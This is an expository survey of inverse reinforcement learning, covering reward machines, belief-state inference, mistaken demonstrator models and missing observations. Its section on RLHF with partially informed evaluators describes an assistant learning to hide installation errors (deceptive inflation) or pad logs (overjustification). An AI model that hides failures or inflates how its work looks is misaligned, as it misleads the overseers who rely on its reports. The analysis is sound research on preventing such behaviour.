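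A reward can also be learned from example answers. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict each next token of good answers, is equivalent to solving an IRL problem with the IQ-Learn objective. The resulting reward is unique up to *potential-based shaping*, the same freedom that GenPQR's normalisation removes. Without discounting, this shaping adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where Φ can be any function of the state.

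Suppose a learner has inferred that completing "The color of the sky" with "is" and then "blue" earns 0 for "is" and 1 for "blue". It could instead give 1 to "is" and 0 to "blue", as long as it also subtracts 1 from the reward for every other word that might follow "is". Each complete answer would keep the same total score and the behaviour wouldn't change, so the example answers don't determine which word deserves the credit. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) takes a different approach to intermediate credit, training a model over unfinished texts with only a right-or-wrong mark for the final answer as supervision.

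Known transitions also help. Sun and van der Schaar describe a result by Ross and colleagues for a learner that only imitates the expert and makes mistakes at a rate ε in situations like the expert's. The bound on its expected number of mistakes over T steps grows as T²ε, because one mistake leads to histories that the expert never produced, where the learner makes more mistakes. If the learner can run its own policy and ask the expert what to do in the histories it reaches, the bound grows only as Tε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, these terms are 100 and 1. Running a policy that writes text takes only computation, but running one in a kitchen requires letting a robot make mistakes there.

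Histories are therefore unusually convenient to use as states in language tasks, because the log is exact, the vocabulary lists every available action, and each prompt starts a new episode. But the history includes only the text. If an annotator prefers the shorter answer because she has read forty long ones that morning, the state does not include that reason. The context window, which limits how much text the model can read at once, also cuts off the history after a fixed number of tokens.

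### Compressing the past with a reward machine

The demonstrator with the coffee doesn't need her whole history. She needs to remember one fact, whether she has been to the kitchen. A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that keeps track of facts like this. It has a finite set of nodes, one of which is the starting node. A labelling function turns each state of the environment into a label, such as "office". At every step the machine reads the new label, gives a reward that depends on the label and the current node, and moves to its next node. Two nodes are enough for her goal:

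| Current node | Reads "office" | Reads "kitchen" |
|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | reward 0, same node | reward 0, go to "has coffee" |
| Has coffee | reward 1, same node | reward 0, same node |

To plan with a reward machine, one forms its *product* with the MDP. Each state of the product is a pair (s, u), where s is a state of the environment and u is a node of the reward machine. The environment's transition probabilities determine the next state s', and the label of s' determines the next node. The product's transitions and rewards depend only on the current pair, so the product is an ordinary finite MDP and the standard theory applies.

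In the example, staying in the office with coffee earns 1 at every step, which is worth 10 in total. Leaving and coming straight back would be worth only 9. In the office without coffee, going to the kitchen is worth 9, and waiting one step first is worth 8.1. Both of her choices are now strictly better than the alternatives, so no tie is needed. She can only ever reach three of the four pairs of room and node.

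Automata can also model dynamics. In *regular decision processes*, which Wang and Li list among the existing models, the next observation depends on the past through properties that a finite automaton can track. A two-node automaton for "tank full" and "tank empty" would make the coffee machine predictable. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) represents the memory for rewards and the memory for transitions as separate automata. If both automata are finite, their product with the environment is also finite.

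For a long time, methods that learned such automata needed to see the rewards. In early work, as Rens and colleagues recount, a designer specified the history-dependent reward in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always" and "eventually". *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) then showed that an agent could learn the machine from experience. Rens and colleagues used L*, a classic algorithm that identifies an automaton by querying its output for chosen inputs. Their agent answered each query by acting until it had produced the required sequence of observations, then noting the rewards. In their treasure hunt, finding a map, hiring a guide, reaching the treasure and selling it, in that order, earned rewards of 10, 70, 95 and 180. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) calls several methods of this period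 fragile when the rewards are noisy. The problem is harder in IRL because there are no rewards to observe.

### Searching for the machine behind the behaviour

Topper and colleagues infer a reward machine from behaviour alone by extending Bayesian IRL. The learner knows the MDP, the labels, the set of possible reward values, and the number n of nodes in the true machine. A candidate machine then consists of two tables, each with a row for every node and a column for every label. One table lists the next node and the other lists the reward. With three nodes, three labels and two possible rewards, there are 3^9 × 2^9, or about ten million, ways to fill in the tables.

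Each data entry must now record the state, the action, and the sequence of labels the expert had seen before acting. To test a candidate, the learner runs each label sequence through it to find which node the expert would have been at. This turns the data into ordinary state–action pairs in the product of the candidate and the MDP. The learner solves that product for its Q-values, then computes the candidate's posterior probability, up to a constant, as in ordinary Bayesian IRL.

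Standard Bayesian IRL would now average over many sampled rewards, but it isn't clear what the average of two automata would be. Topper and colleagues look for the single most probable machine instead, by simulated annealing. This is a random search that often accepts worse candidates at the start, to avoid getting stuck, and becomes stricter as a "temperature" T falls. From the current machine R₁ the search proposes a neighbour R₂, made by changing each table entry at random with a probability that also falls over time. Ordinary annealing would accept R₂ with probability

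min(1, [P(D | R₂)P(R₂) / (P(D | R₁)P(R₁))]^(1/T)), where D is the data.

The trouble with this rule is the size of the numbers. The learner has to assume a very reliable expert (β = 50), since otherwise some wrong machines look more plausible than the true one. The likelihoods of neighbouring machines then differ enormously, and T has to start at 100,000 or more to smooth out the differences. At that temperature the prior has no effect. The prior favours machines with few rewards and few moves between nodes, and with three nodes and two reward values, each extra reward or move makes a machine three times less probable. Raised to the power 1/100,000, a factor of one third becomes 0.99999. The modified rule therefore applies the temperature only to the likelihoods:

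min(1, [P(D | R₂) / P(D | R₁)]^(1/T) × P(R₂) / P(R₁)).

The modification preserves the preference for simple machines throughout the search, but the final score is not a true posterior. In one test, the data covered 25,000 steps and the final temperature was 200, so the data had about the weight of 125 steps. The method gives a best guess without the calibrated uncertainty that made Bayesian IRL attractive.

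Topper and colleagues tested it in three small grid worlds. In each, they ran the search three times, kept the machine with the best score, trained an agent on it, and averaged the agent's true reward over 100 episodes.

| Task | Expert's average reward | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a charger; avoid lava and water, or dry off first | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bring coffee to the office without hitting decorations | 0.55 | 0.68 |
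| The same, with weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent could beat the expert because the expert's behaviour was deliberately noisy, while the agent fully optimised the inferred reward. In the last task, the learner also had to infer that one kind of coffee was better than the other, a preference that a method limited to success and failure can't represent.

These results show that the agents behaved well in the worlds where they learned. They don't show how close the inferred machines were to the true ones, and the learner had the correct number of nodes from the start. Topper and colleagues also never ran the only competing method they knew of, one by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues for all-or-nothing goals, because it has to compare every pair of candidates in advance. That was feasible with the 930 candidates its inventors used, but would take weeks or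 months with millions. The method of Topper and colleagues is faster and handles a wider range of goals, but nobody has measured whether it is more accurate.

### What different histories reveal

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) ask what a learner could recover in principle. Their learner sees the states, labels and actions, but not the rewards or the current node. It knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities in every state after every possible label sequence up to some length. The demonstrator follows the soft policy of maximum causal entropy IRL, so every action has a nonzero probability.

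The method relies on the fact that if the demonstrator behaves differently in the same state after two label sequences, those sequences must have led to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of sequences a *negative example*. In the coffee example, she tends to leave the office after "office" and to stay after "office, kitchen, office", so any machine that explains her behavior needs at least two nodes.

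The algorithm turns all the negative examples into constraints for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Each variable stands for one possible arrow of the machine, such as "from node 1, the label *kitchen* leads to node 2". The algorithm starts with one node and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution. Once it has the arrows, it forms the product of the machine and the MDP and finds the rewards by standard IRL.

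The learner can recover a machine that is *policy-equivalent* to the true one, meaning it would produce the same behaviour in this environment after every label sequence. Shehab and colleagues prove that sequences of length |S|·u² are enough, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper bound on the number of nodes. If the true machine and the learned machine run side by side, they and the environment have at most |S|·u² joint configurations. Any longer sequence must visit one of these twice, and cutting out the loop between the visits leaves a shorter sequence that ends in the same configuration. So if the learned machine were wrong about a long sequence, it would also be wrong about a short one.

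In practice much shorter sequences were enough. In one experiment an agent patrolled four rooms, A to D, in order, on a grid of 16 cells. The bound is 256 for a machine with four nodes, but sequences of length 6 left only six solutions, all of which were the true machine with its nodes renamed. Assuming that the time spent in each room doesn't matter reduced the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solving time from 7 seconds to less than 1. Adding a hallway between the rooms raised the required length to 9, and a block-stacking task with 60 states also needed 9.

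Inference was less successful on another block-stacking task. The robot had to build configuration a and then b without passing through a forbidden configuration d. Success earned a reward of 1 forever, while passing through d earned 0.2 once and then nothing. More than 1,000 different machines with four nodes fitted the behaviour, and so did a smaller one with three. This happened because the robot moved at random after either success or failure, when no action could earn it more than any other. A learner that observes only this later behaviour can't distinguish the two outcomes, although success earns the robot much more reward. People probably produce similar cases, since someone may stop pursuing a goal either because she has achieved it or because she has given up.

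The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), adds a continuous-state robotic arm and real data from experiments with mice. It also covers the case where the learner has to estimate the policy from a finite number of trajectories.

A follow-up, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), removes the labels as well. The learner sees only which cell the agent is in, and must work out which cells count as room A or as a danger zone. The length bound stays the same, but the amount of data is much larger. On the 16-cell patrol task, sequences of up to nine steps produced over 414 million negative examples, taking up about 25 gigabytes.

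An active version of the algorithm instead looks for pairs of histories on which the remaining candidates are evenly split, and asks how the expert would act after each history. It needed 292,000 negative examples and half the computing time. In 96.6% of trials it had narrowed 1,152 candidates down to renamings of the true machine by length 13, whereas random questions still left 378 on average. But the learner must be able to choose any history and ask what the demonstrator would do after it, which is rarely possible with a person going about her day. Shehab and colleagues call the framework a foundational step, not a complete practical solution.

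They also point out that an agent may need memory both to track its progress in a task, which a reward machine captures, and to track what it can't currently see, which is the standard use of a belief state. Their method assumes that all memory is for tracking progress. If the demonstrator returned to the kitchen because she remembered leaving the stove on, the learner would treat the stove as part of her goal.

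### What a finite automaton cannot express

A reward machine can distinguish at most as many histories as it has nodes. Suppose someone borrows cups from the kitchen and wants to return exactly as many as she took, with no limit on the number. If the machine has ten nodes, at least two of the eleven histories in which she borrows 0 to 10 cups must end at the same node. If those are the histories with three cups and with five, the machine will give the same rewards in both for whatever she does next. So if returning three cups earns the reward after she borrowed three, it also earns the reward after she borrowed five, when two are still missing. A machine with more nodes fails in the same way when the number of cups is large enough.

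Goals that compare unlimited quantities, such as sharing the housework equally over a lifetime, all have this problem. Limiting the quantities makes these goals expressible in principle, but often requires a very large machine. A machine that tracks which of 30 promises a person has kept needs a node for every combination, which is 2^30 or about a billion nodes, and the searches described above worked with three or four nodes. The labels also restrict which goals a machine can represent. If it reads only "office" and "kitchen", it can't represent a goal that depends on who else was in the room. More general utility functions over histories avoid these restrictions, but they give the learner far more candidates to choose between.

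A language model's reward model is also finite, because its context window holds a limited number of tokens. It could in principle be written as an automaton with one node for each possible text. In practice, reward machines and embeddings differ in how they generalise. Reward machines assume that only a few facts about the past matter, and a person can read the machine to check which ones. An embedding can reflect thousands of small differences between two pasts, but nobody has to specify which of them the reward depends on, so they are harder to identify.

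## When the demonstrator or the learner sees only part of the world

A demonstrator who returns to the kitchen because she remembers leaving the stove on is acting on something she can't see. To interpret her behaviour correctly, a learner has to model what she knows as well as what she wants.

Three gaps in knowledge can make sensible behaviour look to the learner like a mistake, or like the pursuit of a different goal. The demonstrator may lack information that the learner has, as when a woman walks to a café that the learner knows is closed. The learner may lack information that the demonstrator had, as when the woman changes direction because of a text message that no camera recorded. Or the demonstrator may have false beliefs about how the world works, as when a driver on ice brakes too late because he expects the tyres to grip.

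### A closed café

Suppose the café on the left is closed, the café on the right is open, and a woman goes left. The learner considers two goals, "wants coffee" and "wants to be on the left", and initially treats them as equally likely. Achieving either goal is worth 1, and the Boltzmann constant β is 2.

If the learner assumes that she knows the facts, then for someone who wants coffee, going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 1. She would go left with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If she wants to be on the left, she would go left with probability 0.88. Bayes' rule then gives "wants coffee" a probability of 0.12/(0.12 + 0.88) = 0.12.

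Now suppose she didn't know which café was open, and gave the left one a 0.9 chance and the right one 0.5. If she wants coffee, going left is worth 0.9 to her and going right 0.5, so she goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69. The probability of "wants coffee" falls only to 0.69/(0.69 + 0.88) = 0.44, so we learn little about her goal from her choice.

Her next move is stronger evidence of her goal. She finds the left café closed and crosses to the right. If we treat this as a separate choice, crossing is worth 0.5 to someone who wants coffee and staying is worth 0, so such a person crosses with probability 0.73. Someone who wants to be on the left crosses with probability 0.12. The probability that she wants coffee therefore rises to 0.83. A learner that assumed she knew the facts all along would end at 0.5, because her walk to the left counts against coffee as much as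 her walk back counts for it.

These results depend on the beliefs the learner attributes to her. If she had given the left café a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.9, her first step would have lowered the learner's probability that she wants coffee to 0.26 instead of 0.44. The learner therefore needs some account of where her beliefs come from.

### Belief states

The standard account is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It is an MDP whose state is hidden from the agent. After each action the agent receives an observation z, and O(z | s', a) is the probability of that observation when action a has led to state s'. The agent starts with a belief b, which gives a probability b(s) to each state. After taking action a and observing z, its new belief is

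b'(s') = O(z | s', a) Σ P(s' | s, a) b(s) / P(z | b, a), with the sum running over all states s.

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the observation is taken into account. The factor O then gives more weight to states in which that observation is more likely. Dividing by P(z | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

In Tiger, a standard test problem, an agent faces two doors. Opening the one with a tiger behind it gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent starts from even odds and hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would then be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. If it hears the tiger on the left again,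 its belief rises to 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. An observer who knows where the tiger is and forgets that the agent doesn't would conclude that the agent values listening for its own sake.

The belief contains all the information in the agent's history about the current state. A policy can therefore depend on the belief alone, and the POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. This MDP has a continuous state space even if the original POMDP has only two states, because a belief can be any set of probabilities that add up to 1.

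### Inferring rewards from an agent with limited information

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended the Ng–Russell approach to POMDPs. The learner knows everything about the POMDP, including the transition and observation probabilities and the expert's initial belief, except the reward function.

They begin with the case where the learner knows the expert's whole policy, given as a *finite-state controller*, a graph in which each node specifies an action and has an arrow to the next node for each possible observation. The best controller for Tiger has five nodes, three for listening and two for opening a door. The controller's value is a linear function of the rewards, as in the Ng–Russell condition, so each comparison with another policy gives a linear inequality. But there are now infinitely many other policies, and infinitely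 many beliefs at which to compare them.

Choi and Kim check only beliefs that the expert reaches, and offer three ways to choose a finite set of alternatives:

- *One-step deviations.* At each node, the expert may take any action and follow any arrows once, then return to its usual policy. Tiger has 375 such deviations.
- *Dynamic programming.* The learner adds every possible new node to the controller, each with an action and arrows to existing nodes. A classical theorem says that if a controller isn't optimal, one of these nodes improves on it at some belief. Tiger has 75 of them.
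- *The witness theorem.* For actions the expert already uses, it is enough to take an existing node and redirect one arrow at a time. This leaves 39 new nodes for Tiger.

The savings matter more in larger problems. In the Heaven/Hell problem, the agent must visit a priest to find out which of two places is heaven. The problem has 11 possible observations, and the expert's controller has 18 nodes. There are about 4.6 × 10^15 one-step deviations, and dynamic programming gives about 2.6 × 10^14 nodes, both far too many to use. The witness theorem leaves 3,260, and the computation took about six seconds.

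A linear program then selects a reward that satisfies the inequalities, with an objective that favours wide margins and many zeros. In four of the five test problems, a policy trained on the inferred reward earned as much true reward as the expert. In the fifth, Rock Sample, where a rover has to decide which rocks are worth collecting, the policy earned 13.42 less than the expert's total of about 21. The expert's behaviour was optimal under the inferred reward, so Choi and Kim suspect that the linear program's objective had selected the wrong reward among the many that fit.

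In the more practical case, the learner has only records of the expert's actions and observations. It applies the belief update to these records to reconstruct the expert's belief at every step. It then guesses a reward, solves the POMDP for the best policy under that reward, compares this policy with the expert's behaviour, and adjusts the guess. One version compares the total rewards of the two policies, while two others compare their feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng did for MDPs.

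Comparing features was more reliable. With 2,000 recorded trajectories, both feature-based versions matched the expert in every problem except Rock Sample. There, with a separate feature for nearly every combination of state and action, they earned 17.83 and 19.05 against the expert's 21.11, while the version that compared total rewards earned −26.42. Choi and Kim think this happened because very different rewards can give nearly the same totals. On average, 79% of the computing time went into solving POMDPs for intermediate guesses, and some runs on Rock Sample took more than eight hours, although it has only 129 states.

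These methods solve the café problem only if the learner knows what the woman has seen. A robot's sensor log can provide this information, but a video of a person shows only her surroundings and movements, not which signs she read. The learner must also assume that her beliefs follow from the true transition and observation probabilities, so the methods allow her to lack information but not to be wrong about how the world works.

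### Mistaken beliefs about how the world works

A demonstrator's false beliefs about the dynamics can reverse the evidence about her goal. Suppose a woman controls a cart with two buttons and wants it to go left. She presses the button she thinks moves it left, but the buttons are swapped, so it goes right. If reaching the preferred side is worth 1, β is 2 and the prior odds are even, a learner that assumes she understands the buttons assigns probability 0.88 to the goal "right", while one that knows about her confusion assigns 0.88 to "left". A learner that doesn't know whether she is confused can't tell from the button presses which side she wants.

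In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, an early study of this problem, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) resolved the ambiguity by first watching people perform tasks with known goals. Their algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational under an *internal* model of the dynamics, which may be wrong. It fits a separate Q function for each task and a single internal model for all of them, so that the Q functions make the observed actions likely and satisfy the Bellman equation under the internal model. The learner can then use the estimated model to interpret behaviour in tasks with unknown goals.

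Even when the goal is known, a single task isn't enough to identify the demonstrator's internal model, because any behaviour fits a model in which every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets, all of which a single model has to explain. They also try restricting the model to outcomes that some available action could produce. This restriction helped when a simulated user confused the controls in the same way everywhere, but gave mixed results when the confusion varied by location.

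In a simulated grid world where the user confused the controls, ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the right rewards. It succeeded when the learner first estimated the user's internal model from known tasks and then used it in IRL. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage approach. This result illustrates the wider problem of inferring goals when the planner is unknown.

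Reddy and colleagues then tested their approach with 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a known task. Participants played 45 episodes without help and 45 with help, in an order that varied between them. The learner compared 100 random settings of the game's physics and estimated which one best explained the unassisted play. By this estimate, people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

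The assistance system used this estimate to correct the controls. Whenever a player pressed a key, it worked out where the player expected the craft to go under the internal model, and chose the action that would best achieve this in the real game. With this correction, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also made 84 actions per minute instead of 18. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

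The experiment shows that the estimated model was useful for assisting the players, but not that it matched what they believed. The assisted craft moved 30% more slowly on average, which could have made the game easier whatever the players believed. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people who know the real dynamics may still plan with a simplified version to save effort. The players' goal was known throughout, so inferring unknown rewards was shown to work only in simulation. For a person going about her day, the method would need some activities in which the learner already knows what she wants.

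*Inverse rational control* covers demonstrators that have both a mistaken model of the dynamics and limited information. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019), written with neuroscience in mind, assumes that an animal chooses the best action according to its own model of the world, even if that action is poor by an outsider's standards. The unknowns are the animal's rewards and the dynamics it assumes, and each combination of the two defines a different POMDP.

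The method avoids solving a new POMDP for each guess by training policies in advance that cover the whole range of possible rewards and dynamics. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking technique, represents the animal's belief as a best estimate with a margin of uncertainty. The learner then searches for the rewards and assumed dynamics that make the recorded actions most likely, given what the animal observed. In a laboratory, the experimenter can control and record those observations.

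A later paper with the same title, *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), reports that the method recovered the internal model of a simulated agent. This is a useful check on the algorithm, but the simulated agent planned in the way the method assumes, and real animals may not.

### When the learner doesn't know what the demonstrator saw

A learner watching the woman at the cafés might know that the left one is closed but not whether she has read the sign. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) approaches this situation with *revealed preference* theory, a method from economics. The method first tests whether a record of choices could have come from someone maximising any utility, and only then estimates the utility.

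The classical version concerns a shopper with a budget. At time k the prices are p_k and she buys the bundle x_k. *Afriat's theorem* says that her purchases are consistent with maximising some utility, in which more of any good is better, if and only if there are numbers φ_k and λ_k > 0 such that

φ_s ≤ φ_k + λ_k p_k·(x_s − x_k) for every pair of times k and s.

Here φ_k is the utility of bundle k, and λ_k is the extra utility one more unit of money would have bought at that time. The inequality limits how much better bundle s can be than the one she chose, given how much more it would have cost. A linear program can check whether suitable values of φ_k and λ_k exist.

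For example, suppose that in one week coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, and she spends her budget of 4 on two coffees. The next week the prices are swapped and she buys two teas. Each week, she could have bought the other week's drinks for half the money. The two inequalities are φ_2 ≤ φ_1 − 2λ_1 and φ_1 ≤ φ_2 − 2λ_2. They can't both be true, so no fixed utility of this kind explains her purchases. A standard IRL algorithm would still have returned a reward function and attributed her behaviour to noise.

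One mistaken purchase can make a whole record fail the test, so Krishnamurthy also describes measures of how close a record comes to passing. One measure is the largest fraction of the choices that are consistent with each other, which is one half in this example. If a record passes, the result is a set of possible utilities, since any increasing transformation of a utility leads to the same choices.

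The Bayesian version adds a limit on what the agent knows. The agent decides how carefully to look, with a penalty for looking carefully, then receives a noisy observation of the state and acts. The woman could check the opening hours on her phone, for instance, but may not think it worth the trouble. The learner knows the true state and sees the agent's actions, but doesn't know what the agent observed or how accurate the observation was. It watches the agent in several environments with different rewards.

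Krishnamurthy gives linear inequalities that have a solution exactly when the actions could have come from an agent that chooses optimally how much attention to pay. Each solution gives possible utilities and attention costs. Unlike Choi and Kim's learner, this one does not need a record of everything the expert observed, but it must assume that the agent's attention is optimal and cannot narrow the solutions to a single answer. It also assumes that the agent's initial beliefs match the true frequencies of the states, so the model allows for ignorance but not for false beliefs. The basic result covers single decisions, and an extension covers agents who decide when to stop gathering information.

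### Observations missing from the record

In other cases, the demonstrator knew something about the state that the learner's record leaves out. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (May 2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of all patients, and treatment B to everyone else. If the data doesn't include blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time, but the data fits equally well with doctors who always choose correctly.

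Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are nearly optimal and ask how much information must then be missing. Their method first runs ordinary IRL to find one base reward for all patients. It then freezes that reward and gives each trajectory n its own adjustment:

r(x, a) = base reward(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μ_k) z_n(k, a), with the sum running over k.

Here x is the recorded part of the state, and μ_1, μ_2, ... are a limited number of points in the space of recorded states. The weight κ is largest when x is close to μ_k, so each coefficient z_n(k, a) makes action a more or less attractive near μ_k. The method selects small coefficients that make the recorded actions likely, and the sum of their absolute values measures how much may be missing. Each coefficient counts once per trajectory, however many decisions it affects. The adjustment can therefore represent private knowledge that persists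 over time, unlike the independent shocks in the economists' standard model.

The tests covered three navigation tasks, a simulator of chemotherapy decisions, and intensive care records of treatments for low blood pressure. In the navigation tasks, the expert knew which way to turn at one or two junctions, but the learner saw only its position. In the medical tasks, the researchers hid some of the recorded variables from the learner. Accuracy is the share of the expert's actions that the model matched. For the navigation tasks, it includes only actions near the junctions.

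| Task and what the learner saw | Accuracy of ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one junction | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two junctions, same hidden fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two junctions, separate hidden facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy, all variables but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy, time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
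| Chemotherapy, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Within each task, the adjustment grows as the learner loses relevant information. Two junctions that depend on the same hidden fact need no more adjustment than one, but two that depend on separate hidden facts need more than twice as much. In the intensive care task, giving the learner extra variables that predict little barely changes the adjustment, while giving it the rest of the record cuts the adjustment by more than half.

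The high accuracies are weaker evidence, because the method fits each trajectory's coefficients to the same actions it then tries to match. In intensive care there are 30 points and four actions, so each patient's stay has its own 120 coefficients. Comparing the rows is more informative, since they all have this advantage.

The method also can't prove that information is missing. If some doctors are less skilled than others, or have different goals, it will treat the difference as missing information, because it assumes that all the doctors share one reward and act nearly optimally. Benac and colleagues say that choosing between the two explanations depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors more. They present the result as a guide to how cautiously to use a data set, and warn that the method may be hard to apply when the state has many variables.

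### Feedback from people who see part of the result

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a policy, such as a language model, on a reward inferred from people's comparisons of its responses. These people may not see everything the system did. For example, an assistant that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF under this limitation.

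Their evaluator sees two sequences of observations and forms a belief about what happened in each. B(s | o) is the probability the evaluator gives to the state sequence s after seeing the observations o. The evaluator judges o by its expected return Σ B(s | o) G(s), where G(s) is the true return, meaning the total reward of s. The evaluator then chooses between the two observation sequences according to the Boltzmann formula, with these expected returns in place of the true ones.

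Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns how good a result looks to the evaluator. For example, suppose an assistant can hide error messages when it installs a graphics package. A failed installation has a return of −5, and not attempting one has a return of 0. If the error is visible, the evaluator scores the result as −5. If the log is blank, and the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure and a 90% chance that no installation was attempted, the score is only −0.5, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

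Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The policy looks better than an optimal one because it makes the evaluator overestimate its results more. They also describe *overjustification*, where a policy gives up true return so that the evaluator underestimates its results less. For example, an assistant might print long logs that nobody wants to read so that the evaluator doesn't suspect it of skipping a step. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and standard RLHF selects a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy must show at least one of these problems compared with any optimal policy that looks worse.

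A learner could instead take the evaluator's beliefs into account. Suppose it knows B exactly and has unlimited comparisons. If the evaluator sees everything, the choice probabilities reveal the difference in return between any two sequences, which fixes the return function up to a constant. That is enough to determine the optimal policy. If the evaluator sees only part of the state, the probabilities reveal only differences between expected returns. Two return functions then lead to the same feedback when, apart from a constant, the difference between them meets two conditions:

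- It averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, for every possible sequence of observations.
- It can be written as a sum of rewards for individual states.

Lang and colleagues call the set of all such differences the *ambiguity*. The feedback identifies the return up to a constant if and only if this set contains only zero.

The graphics package example has this ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. Suppose the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, and the true returns are 6 without hiding and 2 with it. Returns of 0 without hiding and 8 with it have the same average, so they would lead to the same feedback. A learner that inferred 0 and 8 would train the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator. Unlike the ambiguity from potential-based shaping, this one can change which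 policy is best.

In the example with the long logs, the ambiguity disappears because returns are sums of state rewards. Suppose a blank log could mean either that a package was installed without printing anything or that the assistant skipped it. Raising the return of one and lowering the return of the other could leave the average unchanged. But the reward for "installed" would then have to change everywhere that state occurs, including in sequences where a later test shows that the package works. The evaluator can recognise the state in those sequences, so the change would affect the feedback.

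Lang and colleagues tested both approaches with a simulated evaluator in four versions of these examples. Standard RLHF never found the optimal policy, while the learner that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain in one of those three, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs are tolerable because they cause proportionally small errors in the inferred return. But it is unclear how to obtain even an approximate model of the beliefs, since they differ between people and nobody has a belief about the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the few features that matter to them, or letting evaluators question the system about what it did. Questioning the system would help only if its answers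 were reliable, and how to obtain reliable answers is an unsolved problem.

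## Turning raw observations into a record of human actions

Standard algorithms need a record of actions and a list of options, but a camera provides neither. Suppose it films a room in a care home. A woman sits in an armchair with the television on, a curtain moves in the draught, a nurse passes the door, and there is an alarm button on the wall.

The learner must first identify the woman, rather than the curtain, as the demonstrator, and keep track of her when the nurse stands in the way. It then has to decide where she ends and her environment begins. Suppose her hand shakes and she knocks over a cup. If the learner treats the tremor as part of her, knocking over the cup is something she did, which suggests that she doesn't mind spills. If it treats the tremor as part of the environment, she only reached for the cup, and the spill is no evidence about what she wants.

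The learner also has to choose a level of description. The same ten seconds of video can be described as hundreds of muscle contractions, one press of a button on the remote, or a decision to watch the news. Muscle movements are easier to read off a video, but goals usually explain decisions rather than individual movements. To group movements into decisions, the learner often needs to know the goal already, since a raised arm may be a greeting or a stretch. It must then divide time into steps, but people don't make one choice per video frame. Finally, it has to specify the action set, meaning all the options the person had at each step, when the video shows only the one they took.

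### An alarm that nobody presses

Suppose the woman doesn't press the alarm, and the learner is trying to infer whether she wants help. Help is worth 1 to her if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't. The Boltzmann constant β is 3, and the prior odds are even.

If the button is within reach, she can press it or leave it alone. Someone who wants help would leave it alone with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.047. Someone who doesn't want help is indifferent in this model and leaves it alone half the time. If she leaves it alone, the probability that she wants help therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.047/(0.047 + 0.5), or about 0.09. If the button is out of reach, she can only leave it alone, whatever she wants, so the probability stays at 0.5.

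The two videos may differ only by a few centimetres between the chair and the wall. A learner that wrongly treats the button as within her reach will assign a high probability to her being fine, and it will make this mistake about the people least able to call for help. If it assigns a 50% chance that she can reach the button, its estimate ends at 0.41.

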